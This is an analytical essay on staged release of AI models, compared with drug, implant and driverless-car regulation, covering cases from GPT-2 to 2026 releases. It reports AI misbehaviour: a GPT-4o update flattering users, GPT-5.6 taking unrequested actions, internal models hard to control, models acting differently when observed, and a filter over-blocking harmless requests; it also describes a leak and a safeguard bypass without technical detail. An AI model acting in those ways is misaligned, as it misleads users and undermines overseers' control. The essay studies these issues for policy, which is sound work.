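The company responsible may also fail before the follow-up ends. *PTC takes a chance on Sangamo’s Fabry disease gene therapy* (Jensen, 2026) reports that PTC Therapeutics agreed to pay up to $211 million for an experimental gene therapy from Sangamo, which was in bankruptcy proceedings. PTC plans to seek approval for the therapy, so it has reason to keep following the trial participants. A failed therapy may have no buyer, even though the people who received it can still carry the inserted gene. Regulators could require companies to set aside money for follow-up before treating anyone.

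Even complete follow-up can be hard to interpret without a comparison group. *Novartis confirms 9 reported cases of tumors in patients treated with Zolgensma* (McKenzie, 2026) describes reports of tumours after treatment with Zolgensma, a gene therapy for the muscle-wasting disease spinal muscular atrophy. Nobody has shown that the therapy caused them. Before treatments existed, many children with the most severe form of the disease died very young, so little is known about how many tumours to expect in those who now survive.

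Analysing the tumours may help, as it did with Skysona. In May 2026, Children's Hospital of Philadelphia (2026) reported a brain tumour in a child who had received a gene therapy that used an adeno-associated virus, as Zolgensma does. The researchers found DNA from the treatment inserted in the tumour's DNA. The FDA had already halted two trials of such therapies in January, according to BioCentury's *Can FDA tolerate cancer risk for rare pediatric disease gene therapies?* (2026). Earlier evidence had been more reassuring. In an early haemophilia trial, for example, researchers had found no liver cancer after 12 to 15 years.

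Some families learned about the Zolgensma reports at appointments with their neurologists and then warned others on social media. Novartis had confirmed nine cases by November 2026, but one parent had been told of only two.

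## How AI systems have been released in stages

An AI company can let people use a model by running it on the company's own servers or by publishing the model's weights, the numbers produced by training. A company that hosts a model can switch it off for everyone at once, which nobody can do with a gene therapy or an artificial hip. Once the weights are public, anyone can keep a copy, so a recall won't work.

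### GPT-2 and Stable Diffusion

The term "staged release" became familiar in AI with GPT-2, a text generator from OpenAI. In February 2019, OpenAI published only the smallest of four versions because it feared people would use the largest to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. It published the second version in May, the third in August and the largest in November. Anyone could use GPT-2 from the first day, but only in a weaker form. Today the term usually means giving the full model to a few people first.

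OpenAI and outside researchers used the nine months to study the risks. In a survey, readers found text from the largest version only slightly more credible than text from the next largest. Another team showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse before it released the last version. But the third version had been public for only eleven weeks, so that finding mostly concerned misuse that appears quickly. In August, while OpenAI was still withholding the largest version, two researchers from Brown University published their own copy of it, which they had trained for about $50,000.

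Stability AI moved much faster with Stable Diffusion, a program that makes images from written descriptions. In August 2022, the company let testers use it on hosted servers and gave the weights to selected researchers. Within two weeks, somebody leaked the weights, and the company then published them officially. People could run the program at home and remove its filter for sexual images. Stability AI could no longer withdraw the model, even if it discovered problems that a longer first stage might have revealed.

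### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, praised bad plans, and encouraged users' anger and doubts. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

The update had done well on OpenAI's automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it first had seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and trusted the favourable results. It later attributed the problem partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and admitted that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback.

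A larger trial of the same kind would not have helped, because flattery tends to earn approval. Users' ratings were a surrogate endpoint, like tumour shrinkage in a cancer trial, and the update improved the ratings while making the model worse. People noticed the mistake quickly because the flattery was blatant and ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users. Subtler flattery might have kept getting good ratings for months while gradually making some people more dependent on the chatbot or more certain of a false belief.

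### Claude Mythos and Fable

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, so Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before attackers had a comparable model. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* that the first group was 40 companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Google. Mozilla used the model to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser.

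The restriction reportedly failed on the day the model was announced. According to a Bloomberg report that Quiroz-Gutierrez describes, a handful of people in a private online chat gained access to the model, including one who worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group used details about Anthropic's practices, which hackers had taken from another company, to guess where to find it. They still had access two weeks later, though they apparently did not use the model for attacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's systems.

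Although access was limited to 40 companies, David Lindner, a security executive at another firm, thought that thousands of employees probably had it, making a leak almost inevitable. If 2,000 people have access and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing it on, the chance that at least one does so is 86%. Anthropic later extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries, according to its page *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Each new member can repair its software, but also adds people who could leak access.

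On 9 June, nine weeks after the first announcement, Anthropic released a public version called Fable 5. It used the same underlying model as Mythos 5, the new restricted version, but had much stronger safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* reports that Fable 5 passes certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older and weaker model. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reports that at least 95% of sessions did not use the older model. Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management, told Nolan that the company was releasing Fable 5 because it had become more confident in its safeguards. Unlike in a drug trial, the decision to widen access did not depend mainly on what had happened to the first users.

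Researchers at Amazon got past the safeguards almost immediately. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that they had the model identify several software flaws and, in one case, produce code that showed how to exploit the flaw. On 12 June, the US government responded with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reports that the order also covered foreign staff at Anthropic. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

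The restricted stage probably did little to test these safeguards. Glasswing's members were looking for ways to break into software, so they needed a model that would help with the requests that Fable 5 blocks. Anthropic had tested the safeguards in other ways, including with outside experts, but the public still received a different product from the one the first group had used.

Anthropic concluded that the government had overestimated the danger. Several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford University who had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research, agreed. He found no risk beyond those that other public models already posed, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers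 during cybersecurity review* (2026).

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The episode shows how fast a hosted model can be stopped, especially compared with Makena, which stayed on sale for twelve years. But the two sides had not agreed beforehand on what would justify a halt. Anthropic and several other companies have since begun work on a common scale for such bypasses. The draft scale is based on how much a bypass adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to use and to find.

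Mythos itself remains restricted. In November 2026, its latest version, Mythos 5.2, was still available only to vetted security teams and life scientists.

### GPT-5.6 and Gemini 4

OpenAI controlled its next release much more tightly at first, but only briefly. On 26 June, it gave GPT-5.6 to roughly 20 customers whose participation it had disclosed to the US government. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) explains that the government had asked for this limited start. OpenAI agreed but objected to making such a process the norm, arguing that it keeps good tools from the people who need them, including those who defend computer systems.

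OpenAI wanted to learn from the preview whether its safeguards stopped misuse and whether they got in the way of legitimate work. It opened the models to the public on 9 July (Android Authority, *OpenAI's GPT‑5.6 models are here*, 2026), so the preview lasted 13 days.

Some of OpenAI's most useful evidence came from a test that exposed no users to the new model. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes this "deployment simulation", in which researchers took past ChatGPT conversations, had the new model rewrite the last reply in each, and used software to look for replies that broke OpenAI's rules. They predicted, for example, that about 9 in every 100,000 replies would break the rule against harassment. They also expected forbidden sexual content to rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and unacceptable replies about mental health to fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. When they tried the method on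 an earlier model whose real rates they knew, their predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.2.

A simulation like this can detect immediate failures that are far too rare to show up reliably in a small preview. But it examines one reply at a time, so its verified horizon is in effect one reply. If a chatbot isolates someone from their friends over six months, each reply may look acceptable. The simulation also starts from conversations that users had with an older model, so it cannot show how they would behave after months with the new one.

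OpenAI looked for faults in the model itself as well as for misuse. In separate tests on programming tasks, it found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than its predecessor to take actions the user had not asked for, although this remained rare. It found this fault by testing the model directly rather than by following the first customers. Some of the consequences could be slow to appear. For example, a small unwanted change to a program could cause a failure a year later.

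Google used a similar arrangement twice in the autumn. On 30 September, it announced that it would withhold Gemini 4 Argon from the public for the time being, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Trusted security teams got access first, and Google had not set a date for general access, according to Kanchwala's *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* (2026). Developers, businesses and consumers all gained access on 13 October, as Kavukcuoglu announced in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Access in Google's Gemini app was limited to paying subscribers, according to Oberoi's *Gemini 4 Argon is finally here* (2026).

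Gemini 4 Carbon followed on 28 October, again going to security teams first. *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that wider access began on 10 November for developers, businesses and people on Google's Ultra plan, which costs at least $100 a month. The price limits how many consumers can use Carbon, but it doesn't select them by risk, and developers can build Carbon into products for other people.

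### What the stages were for

The restricted stages for GPT-5.6, Argon and Carbon were similar in purpose, and not by coincidence. Each also lasted exactly 13 days, which may be coincidental.

| Model | Restricted stage | Length | First users | Main stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, largest version | February to November 2019 | 9 months | The public, with weaker versions | Study misuse, such as fake news and spam |
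| Claude Mythos Preview, until Fable 5 | 7 April to 9 June 2026 | 9 weeks | 40 companies, later about 150 more organisations | Let defenders repair software; build safeguards |
| Claude Mythos, with fewer safeguards | Since 7 April 2026 | Over 7 months so far | Vetted organisations | Prevent cyberattacks and biological misuse |
| GPT-5.6 | 26 June to 9 July 2026 | 13 days | About 20 customers | Meet a government request; test safeguards |
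| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September to 13 October 2026 | 13 days | Security teams | Give defenders a head start |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 28 October to 10 November 2026 | 13 days | Security teams | Give defenders a head start |

Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* describes using early access to give a head start to defenders such as governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications companies. When Google released a smaller security model to a limited group in July, its security leads said the limit would give defenders a head start and reduce misuse, according to Quartz (2026).

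Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, built a mathematical model of such a head start. A defender has to find a flaw, write a repair, test it and publish it, and then wait for people to install it. An attacker only has to find the flaw and build a working attack, or work backwards from the published repair. At most of these steps, the chance of success depends on which AI model the person can use. Once an attack works, the damage in each period is

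d × (1 − c),

where d is the damage to a completely unprotected population and c is the share of computers with the repair. After publication, c grows at a steady rate until it reaches 1.

Suppose a new AI model reveals a flaw that nobody could find before. Defenders take 10 days to repair it, after which 5% of computers install the repair each day. Attackers need two days with the model to build an attack. If both sides get the model on the same day, the attacks begin on day 2 and do as much damage as 18 days of attacks with every computer unprotected. If defenders get the model 13 days before attackers, the attacks begin on day 15, when a quarter of computers already have the repair. The damage falls by about two thirds, to the equivalent of 5.6 days.

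This example shows why a two-week stage can be worthwhile, though it is somewhat optimistic because it leaves out attackers who study the published repair during the head start. Landolt and colleagues find that defenders do better when they get the model first than when everyone gets it at once or nobody gets it. The best length for the head start depends on how much it protects and how much is lost through the delay. Their estimates of what each AI model can do came from a panel of other AI models, so the general argument is more reliable than any particular number of days.

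In this argument, a longer stage helps only because it gives people time to repair more computers. The argument does not involve harms that develop slowly among the AI system's own users. Even the nine weeks of Mythos Preview were too short to reveal a harm that takes three months to appear.

The Mythos restriction has lasted much longer, but it works more like the special distribution rules for thalidomide than like a trial, because it keeps known dangers away from people who might misuse the model. Anthropic requires customers to let it keep their data for 30 days by default, to monitor for misuse. That is reasonable for spotting someone who is planning a cyberattack, but too short to connect a problem that appears in December with what the model did in May, unless somebody kept other records.

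The choice of first users can also prevent a restricted stage from revealing delayed harms. Security teams are sensible first users if the danger is a cyberattack, since they have the most to gain. But they use the model at work, for a narrow set of technical tasks. Suppose heavy use of a chatbot worsened depression in some teenagers after a year. A restricted stage among security teams would not reveal this even if it lasted five years, because the people at risk would not be in it.

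The announcements of GPT-5.6 and of the Mythos and Fable models describe continued testing and monitoring after release, but no plan to follow the first users for a year or more. Researchers at MIT and OpenAI did follow 981 people using ChatGPT for four weeks, in a randomised trial reported in 2025. Those who chose to use it more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it by the end, although lonelier people may have used it more. The trial was much closer to what is needed to detect slow harms than any of the restricted stages in the table, but it was still short and took place after hundreds of millions of people had started using ChatGPT.

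None of these stages was designed to detect slow harm. Those that ended within weeks were meant to prevent misuse, improve safeguards or give defenders time. Following the first users would give at least some warning of slow harm, and it does not require holding back everyone else. Companies might fairly object to a year's delay for all users, because it would be very costly and users would turn to a competitor whose model was no safer.

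### Rules that encourage staging

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter lists staged access as an example of a suitable precaution. A company might start by limiting access to vetted users and withholding the model's weights, then expand access gradually based on what it observes after release.

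Making expansion depend on results from real use would suit a slow harm quite well. The code also requires companies to consider harmful manipulation, which could take time to show, alongside weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI systems. But staging is only one of the options the code lists, and the code does not say how long a stage should last, so a company could follow it with a 13-day stage.

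The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a US executive order of 2 June, asks officials to design a voluntary framework with three steps. A company would first find out whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model". It could then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets access. Finally, the company and the government would choose the trusted partners together.

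Whether a model is covered depends on a classified test of its cyber capabilities, so a model that was very good at manipulating people but poor at hacking could fall outside the framework. Existing government tests are only a little broader. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests models by agreement with their developers, concentrates on cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

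Thirty days is also a maximum. According to Mondaq, the government had earlier considered a 90-day review period. This would have allowed more thorough testing, but officials would still have learned very little about harms that take a year to appear. The order does not require anyone to monitor a model's users after release.

Outsiders cannot easily judge how the framework works in practice. Officials finalised it in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that only companies taking part would know the details. It was unclear who would qualify as a trusted partner, or whether foreign governments could, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Secrecy is defensible for the cyber tests, since attackers could learn from them, but harder to defend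 for the rules on who gets access and when.

The order makes review voluntary and rules out compulsory licensing, but Mondaq suggests that taking part may become close to compulsory in practice. Companies have a good reason to cooperate, because ten days after signing the order, the government used export controls to take Fable 5, a public model, offline.

### Permits for driverless cars

Regulators have gone much further in staging the release of driverless cars, where they can limit the area, the number of vehicles and the hours of operation, and decide whether a human must supervise.

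US federal safety standards were written for cars with human drivers. A manufacturer generally needs an exemption to put a car without a steering wheel on the road, and federal law has capped the usual kind of exemption at 2,500 vehicles a year. In 2020, the delivery company Nuro received an exemption for up to 5,000 vehicles over two years. The House of Representatives passed a bill in 2017 to raise the cap in steps to 100,000, but it never became law. The cap was still 2,500 in early 2026, when a new House bill proposed 90,000. The cap does not apply to driverless cars that keep the usual controls and meet the standards, because they do not need an exemption.

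If each of the 2,500 cars allowed under the cap drives 40,000 miles a year, the fleet covers 100 million miles. Human drivers in the United States have a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so a fleet three times as dangerous would average more than three deaths a year, with at least a 95% chance of one or more. A year of driving under the cap could therefore be enough to show that a fleet was much more dangerous than human drivers, but not that it was slightly safer.

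Crashes happen without delay, so observing more driverless cars can substitute for observing them for longer. If the software and the roads stay the same, 2,500 cars in one year provide about as much evidence about crashes as 250 cars in ten years. This makes staged exposure much easier to use against crashes than against a slow harm from a chatbot. With the joint tablet, more users could not substitute for more time.

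California approves self-driving cars in stages. Its Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and commercial use. A second agency, the Public Utilities Commission, decides whether a company may charge passengers. In June 2022, it let Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, charge for rides in up to 30 driverless cars. The cars could operate only in parts of San Francisco, between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at no more than 30 miles an hour and not in heavy rain or fog.

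In August 2023, the commission allowed Cruise and its rival Waymo to offer paid rides throughout the city at any hour, despite objections from city officials. A week later, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine. The Department of Motor Vehicles opened an investigation and asked Cruise to halve its fleet in the meantime, to 50 cars by day and 150 at night, and Cruise agreed.

Then, on 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It found the cars unsafe for public use and accused the company of misrepresenting their safety. The department said Cruise had at first not shown it the part of the video in which the car dragged the woman. Cruise disputed this, but in 2024 it admitted giving federal investigators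 a false report about the crash.

The suspension came 22 days after the crash and 75 days after the commission lifted its limits. It might have come sooner if the regulators had not depended on Cruise for information. But once Cruise took its driverless cars off the road, they could not injure anyone else, and past riders faced no delayed harm.

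## Which conditions of medical staging hold for AI

Staging works for drugs and implants because most of them meet six conditions. A regulator can count who has received the product, and each patient's injury is separate from everyone else's. Early patients resemble later ones, and the product stays the same while results are pending. Sales can stop, and someone outside the company has the power to stop them. The Makena and ASR cases showed that medicine does not always meet these conditions, but AI systems can fail all six.

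### Who is exposed

Capping the number of people who take a drug limits the damage because the harm usually stays with them. AI systems also affect people who never use them, such as the pedestrian in San Francisco, who was not a Cruise customer. Suppose a company restricts a new model to 1,000 customers, and ten of them are large employers that each use it to screen 50,000 job applicants a year. The model's mistakes can harm up to 500,000 applicants a year, most of whom have never heard of it.

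A regulator can limit how a system is used instead of how many customers it has. California limited where and when Cruise could drive, which also limited how many pedestrians its cars encountered. A similar rule could cap the number of applicants a model may screen. Such limits are harder to set for a general-purpose model, which one customer may use for hiring and another for writing software. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, add that the companies that deploy a model often did not build it and may lack the expertise or information to test it properly.

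Closing a model to outsiders does not end exposure, because the developer's staff may still use it. Carpenter and Ezell point out that a drug that never reaches the market sits on a shelf, with little risk that someone will take it and use it for something else. But thieves can copy an unreleased AI model, and staff can use it for real work. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that unreleased models were responsible for some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

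Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with a dispute at OpenAI and Anthropic in November 2026. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and had found them difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. Some people wanted to keep future models for internal use only, and others wanted to stop training new ones. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security.

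Keeping a model internal caps its customers at zero, which is a sensible precaution against misuse by the public but a weak one against harm from the model's own actions. If an internal model leaves a subtle flaw in software, the flaw can reach the public in a later product. Internal use also provides little evidence about how the model would affect ordinary people. The staff who would notice a problem work for the company that would have to pay to fix it, and some of them told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

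Lawmakers have started to treat internal use as a form of exposure. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies that the EU's AI Act may apply to models they never release. *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, 2026) argues that safeguards must cover risky internal uses as well as public releases. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, already requires large developers to give the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects that how California applies the law will matter around the world. But a slow harm of moderate size would probably not count as catastrophic, so the summaries California receives could omit it.

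### Harm that appears only at scale

Estimates of how much harm a cap on users prevents assume that ten times as many users means ten times as many injuries. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) surveyed 76 experts for *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* and found support for releasing powerful models in stages, but some respondents warned that a small first stage may miss risks that emerge only at larger scales.

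For example, suppose a hiring model wrongly rejects 20% of suitable applicants, and each person applies to ten employers. If every employer uses a different model and the models make independent mistakes, the chance that all ten wrongly reject the same person is about 1 in 10 million. If all ten use the same model, and it judges a person the same way each time, the chance is 20%. A pilot with one employer would find a 20% error rate in either case, so it could not show that a fifth of suitable applicants would be rejected everywhere once every employer used the model.

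Other harms come from AI systems interacting with one another, for example when two trading programs drive a price down by reacting to each other's sales. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of systems. One hundred systems form 4,950 pairs, while 10,000 form about 50 million. If 1 pair in a million causes an accident each year, the smaller group will average about one accident every 200 years, and the larger group about 50 a year.

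If the harm comes from pairs, the safe expansion after a clean result is smaller, because the earlier upper bound of about 3g injuries for a g-fold expansion rises to about 3g².

| Expansion after a clean first stage | Injuries at most, if each user's risk is separate | Accidents at most, if pairs cause them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 6 | 12 |
| 10 times | 30 | 300 |
| 100 times | 300 | 30,000 |

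Smaller steps help with harms of this kind. They do not help much if the harm begins only at a threshold, such as when most of a market relies on one model, because every stage below the threshold will look safe.

One partial remedy is to concentrate the first users in one place. If every employer in one town used the screening model, researchers could check whether more suitable applicants were out of work there than in a similar town without the model. Vaccine researchers sometimes assign whole communities to a vaccine for a similar reason. This remedy doesn't work for harms to a national election or the world's financial markets, because neither has a small version where the model could be tried first.

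Drug regulators do not have a good method that AI regulators could borrow for detecting harms that depend on social conditions. *Safe before sale* (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2023), a study of what AI regulators could learn from the FDA, notes that the agency mostly assesses the safety of a single product in a narrow use. The study gives the example of medical software that misjudged the needs of Black patients because it relied on past healthcare spending. Trials and monitoring of individual devices may not reveal such a problem because it depends on inequalities in the wider society.

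### Whether the first users resemble the rest

People who join a drug trial usually have the disease the drug is meant to treat, so their results are a reasonable guide for later patients. Security teams got the first access to several AI models in 2026, but their experience is a much poorer guide to how a chatbot will affect teenagers.

Some of the experts surveyed by Uuk and colleagues pointed out that anyone planning serious misuse can wait for the full release, whereas the timing of a drug's side effects does not depend on when the trial ends. A first stage without misuse is therefore weak evidence that none will follow the full release, however long the stage lasts. An AI system may also behave differently when it detects that it is being observed, so its good behaviour in a closely watched group may not continue elsewhere.

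To detect harms to ordinary users, a company could choose the first group by lottery from everyone who wants the model. Suppose 1 person in 100 is prone to delusions, and a year of heavy chatbot use makes 1 in 10 of those people seriously ill. A random group of 3,000 would include about 30 vulnerable people, of whom about three would fall ill, and the chance of at least one case would be 95%. A group of 3,000 security engineers who use the model only for work might have no cases at all. A lottery would also partly answer one expert's objection that restricting early access creates inequality. It would still miss people who have no interest in a new model until their school or employer adopts it.

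### Products that change before the results arrive

Natalizumab was the same drug in 2017 as in 2004, so doctors could use early patients' outcomes to estimate the risk for later patients. Anthropic released Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 between June and November 2026, about one version every eleven weeks. At that pace, Fable 5 will have four successors by the time its first users reach one year, and hardly anyone will have used any single version for a full year.

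If the first weeks of use caused the harm, as with the joint tablet, an injury caused by Fable 5 would appear while the person was using a much later model. A company that sorted complaints by the model in use when the injury appeared would blame the wrong one.

How well evidence about an old version applies to a new one depends on what caused the harm. If people become lonelier because they talk to chatbots instead of friends, the next version will probably have a similar effect. If the harm comes from a quirk of one version, like the flattery in the GPT-4o update, the next version may remove it or introduce a different one. Evidence of harm therefore carries over better than evidence of safety. Finding harm in one version is a good reason to check its successors for the same problem, but the next version may have a new problem even if the current one is safe.

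Suppose each new version has a 10% chance of changing the behaviour relevant to a slow harm. After four updates, the chance that a finding of no harm in the original version still applies is 0.9⁴, or 66%. With a 20% chance of change per update, it falls to 41%.

Developers will probably argue that each update is a small change from a version with a good record. Medical device makers have used that argument for decades, and the ASR hip shows where it can lead. The Ada Lovelace Institute describes "predicate creep", in which the FDA clears each device because it resembles an earlier one, until after several generations the devices are far from the use the agency first approved. Rerunning all the old tests on each new version is worthwhile, but those tests cover only behaviour that somebody thought to check.

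A model can also change without a new release. Carpenter and Ezell note that customers can train it further or connect it to other software, and either may alter its risks. Thousands of customers of one AI model may in effect be using different products, which would make it harder for regulators to pool their experiences than those of thousands of people with the same hip implant.

### What a withdrawal can reverse

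According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received the June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 at 5:21 p.m. and announced the shutdown the same day. Its other models stayed available, which probably made the shutdown much less disruptive. If a hospital depended on a model with no substitute, withdrawing it suddenly could cause harm, much as multiple sclerosis can return severely when a patient stops taking natalizumab.

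Switching off a model prevents new exposure but does not undo its earlier effects. Programs it wrote keep running, and applicants it wrongly rejected still do not have the job.

A developer cannot prevent new exposure once it has published a model's weights. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants regulators to be able to compel developers, businesses that use a model, and sites that host it to suspend or retire a harmful one. That would make new copies harder to find but would not remove the copies people already have.

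In the survey by Uuk and colleagues, staged deployment included a period of hosted access before the weights were published. Several experts objected that staging would not apply to open models, and that it might be less useful for a model whose weights would become public anyway. Staging does end with publication, but this makes the hosted period more important, because it is the last time developers can stop the release if they find evidence of harm. For a harm that takes two years to appear, however, the hosted period would have to last more than two years, and by then few people would want the model.

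The US government's review of new models appears to get this backwards, since it reportedly exempts open-weight models from American companies (Hess 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*). A chatbot can make people dependent on it without being the most capable on the market. The usual defence of such an exemption, that open models tend to be less capable than the best hosted ones, is fair for cyberattacks but not for dependence.

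### Who can enforce a limit

The US government showed in June that it could enforce stages as well as a complete halt. *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, allowed trusted security teams to regain access to Mythos 5 while Fable 5 remained restricted. This resembled licensing a drug for a narrow group of patients.

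A drug company knows before a trial begins what results the regulator will expect, but Anthropic had no published criteria to plan for before the US government ordered it to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic says the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company called the action disproportionate.

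Limits on internal models are harder to enforce because the regulator must first know that the models exist. Carpenter and Ezell explain that a company must register a drug with the FDA before testing it on people in the United States, and that hospitals, research funders and insurers also see much of what happens. An AI company, however, can train and test a model in private. The largest training runs use so much computing power that data centre operators could report them, but smaller modifications would escape notice. Inspection also requires many staff: US government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and Carpenter and Ezell found nothing similar for AI.

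Even the FDA has trouble enforcing its conditions. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further research. But drug companies have a reason to stay on good terms with the agency, because they will need its approval for their next product. AI companies release new models every few months, so this incentive could be even stronger for them if they needed approval.

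A national regulator also has little control over developers abroad. Carpenter and Ezell consider this a bigger problem for AI than for drugs because a model's effects can spread widely across borders, and strict rules may encourage companies to move their work elsewhere. But they note that competition between countries does not always weaken rules. Europe once had looser drug regulation than the United States and gradually moved towards the stricter American approach.

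### The debate over drug-style approval

The Ada Lovelace Institute concluded from 20 expert interviews and a review of earlier research that general-purpose AI models are at least as complex as the FDA's highest-risk medical devices, and more novel. It recommends requiring developers to prove to a regulator that a model is safe before selling it. The FDA gained a similar power over drugs in 1938, after an untested solvent in a medicine killed more than 100 people. The institute would like AI regulators to have such powers before a disaster happens.

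Approval alone would do little about slow harm, because it would rest on tests that end before the harm appears. The institute's other proposals are more relevant, because they would have regulators monitor models after release, demand new evidence from developers and suspend models that prove harmful.

Carpenter and Ezell are more doubtful. They suspect that AI does not yet meet the conditions for approval regulation, which they define as compulsory testing combined with the regulator's power to refuse permission. Apart from enforcement, their main concern is that nobody has well-established ways to measure the most serious risks. Drug regulators know that many drugs damage the liver and how to detect the damage, whereas AI testers mostly look for dangers that someone has already imagined. Banks had the same problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when their stress tests did not include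 a severe enough fall in house prices.

This objection is stronger against approving a product than against capping exposure to it. A regulator needs to know what to test for before deciding that a product is safe. A cap limits even unforeseen harm, as it would have with the ASR hip, but the regulator still needs a way to notice harm among the first users before lifting the cap.

Carpenter and Ezell do not think the obstacles are permanent. American drug law began in 1906 with the power to inspect and remove products already on sale. In 1962 it began requiring companies to prove that their drugs worked. AI regulators could likewise start with reporting rules and learn from them. Carpenter and Ezell admit that this gradual approach could fail badly if the first serious accident is hard to recover from.

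In 2024, experts generally saw staging as useful but not as a priority. Uuk and colleagues asked about 27 measures and recommended eight, including independent audits before release and the reporting of safety incidents, but not staged deployment. At least 91% of respondents considered each measure technically feasible, but the researchers had told them to assume that it was legally required and overseen by a competent regulator. Only a quarter of the people invited completed the survey, and about six of the 76 respondents worked in industry. The survey also included a warning that staging can create false assurance if it misses a major risk, which fits the short stages of 2026 well.

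Critics of licensing also object to the delay and paperwork. The Ada Lovelace Institute acknowledges that a multi-stage drug trial can cost tens of millions of dollars, which favours large companies, and suggests lighter rules for small developers with few users. A cap fits that suggestion, because a small developer could stay below it without expensive trials. Secret rules add to large companies' advantage. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that mainly big companies had read the government's review framework, while open-source developers were largely left out.

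Waiting for a new model usually harms a person less than waiting for the only treatment for a fatal disease. If a regulator held back every new model for a year, the public would still have last year's models and would lose only the improvement. That loss could be large when progress is fast, and it could be dangerous for a security team whose attackers had something newer. Some benefits also do not depend on a public release. Mills reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had been open for more than 150 years. Some people therefore favour keeping the strongest models inside the companies and offering outsiders products based on them. This would reduce the harm from delay, but the risks of internal use would remain, and a few companies would gain even more power.

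### What is easier with AI

Companies that host AI models can record every conversation, whereas doctors often do not know whether a patient took the tablets. If researchers suspected in 2028 that a model had given harmful advice in 2026, the logs could show who had received it, and the company could warn them. Stored blood served a similar purpose in the investigations of natalizumab and Dengvaxia. But keeping private conversations for years creates a serious privacy risk, so it may be better to do this only for a group of users who agree to it. Logs also do not record what happens outside the chat. If a user stops using the model, someone would have to follow up to find out whether they became too ill to continue or got bored.

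Fast withdrawal gives only limited protection against slow harm. In the earlier example of a product that harmed 1 in 1,000 users after two years, a halt six months after the first case came too late for 32 people. An immediate halt would still have come too late for 16, because 16,000 people had already started using the product. Withdrawal helps more if, as with PML, the risk grows with continued use.

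All copies of a model can be identical, and a company can store an old version for years. It could let the first group keep using the original while everyone else moved to newer versions, so that at least some people would spend a full year with the same product. The original would still be available for study if those users later fell ill. But identical copies share the same flaws, so a mistake one copy makes is likely to occur everywhere at once.

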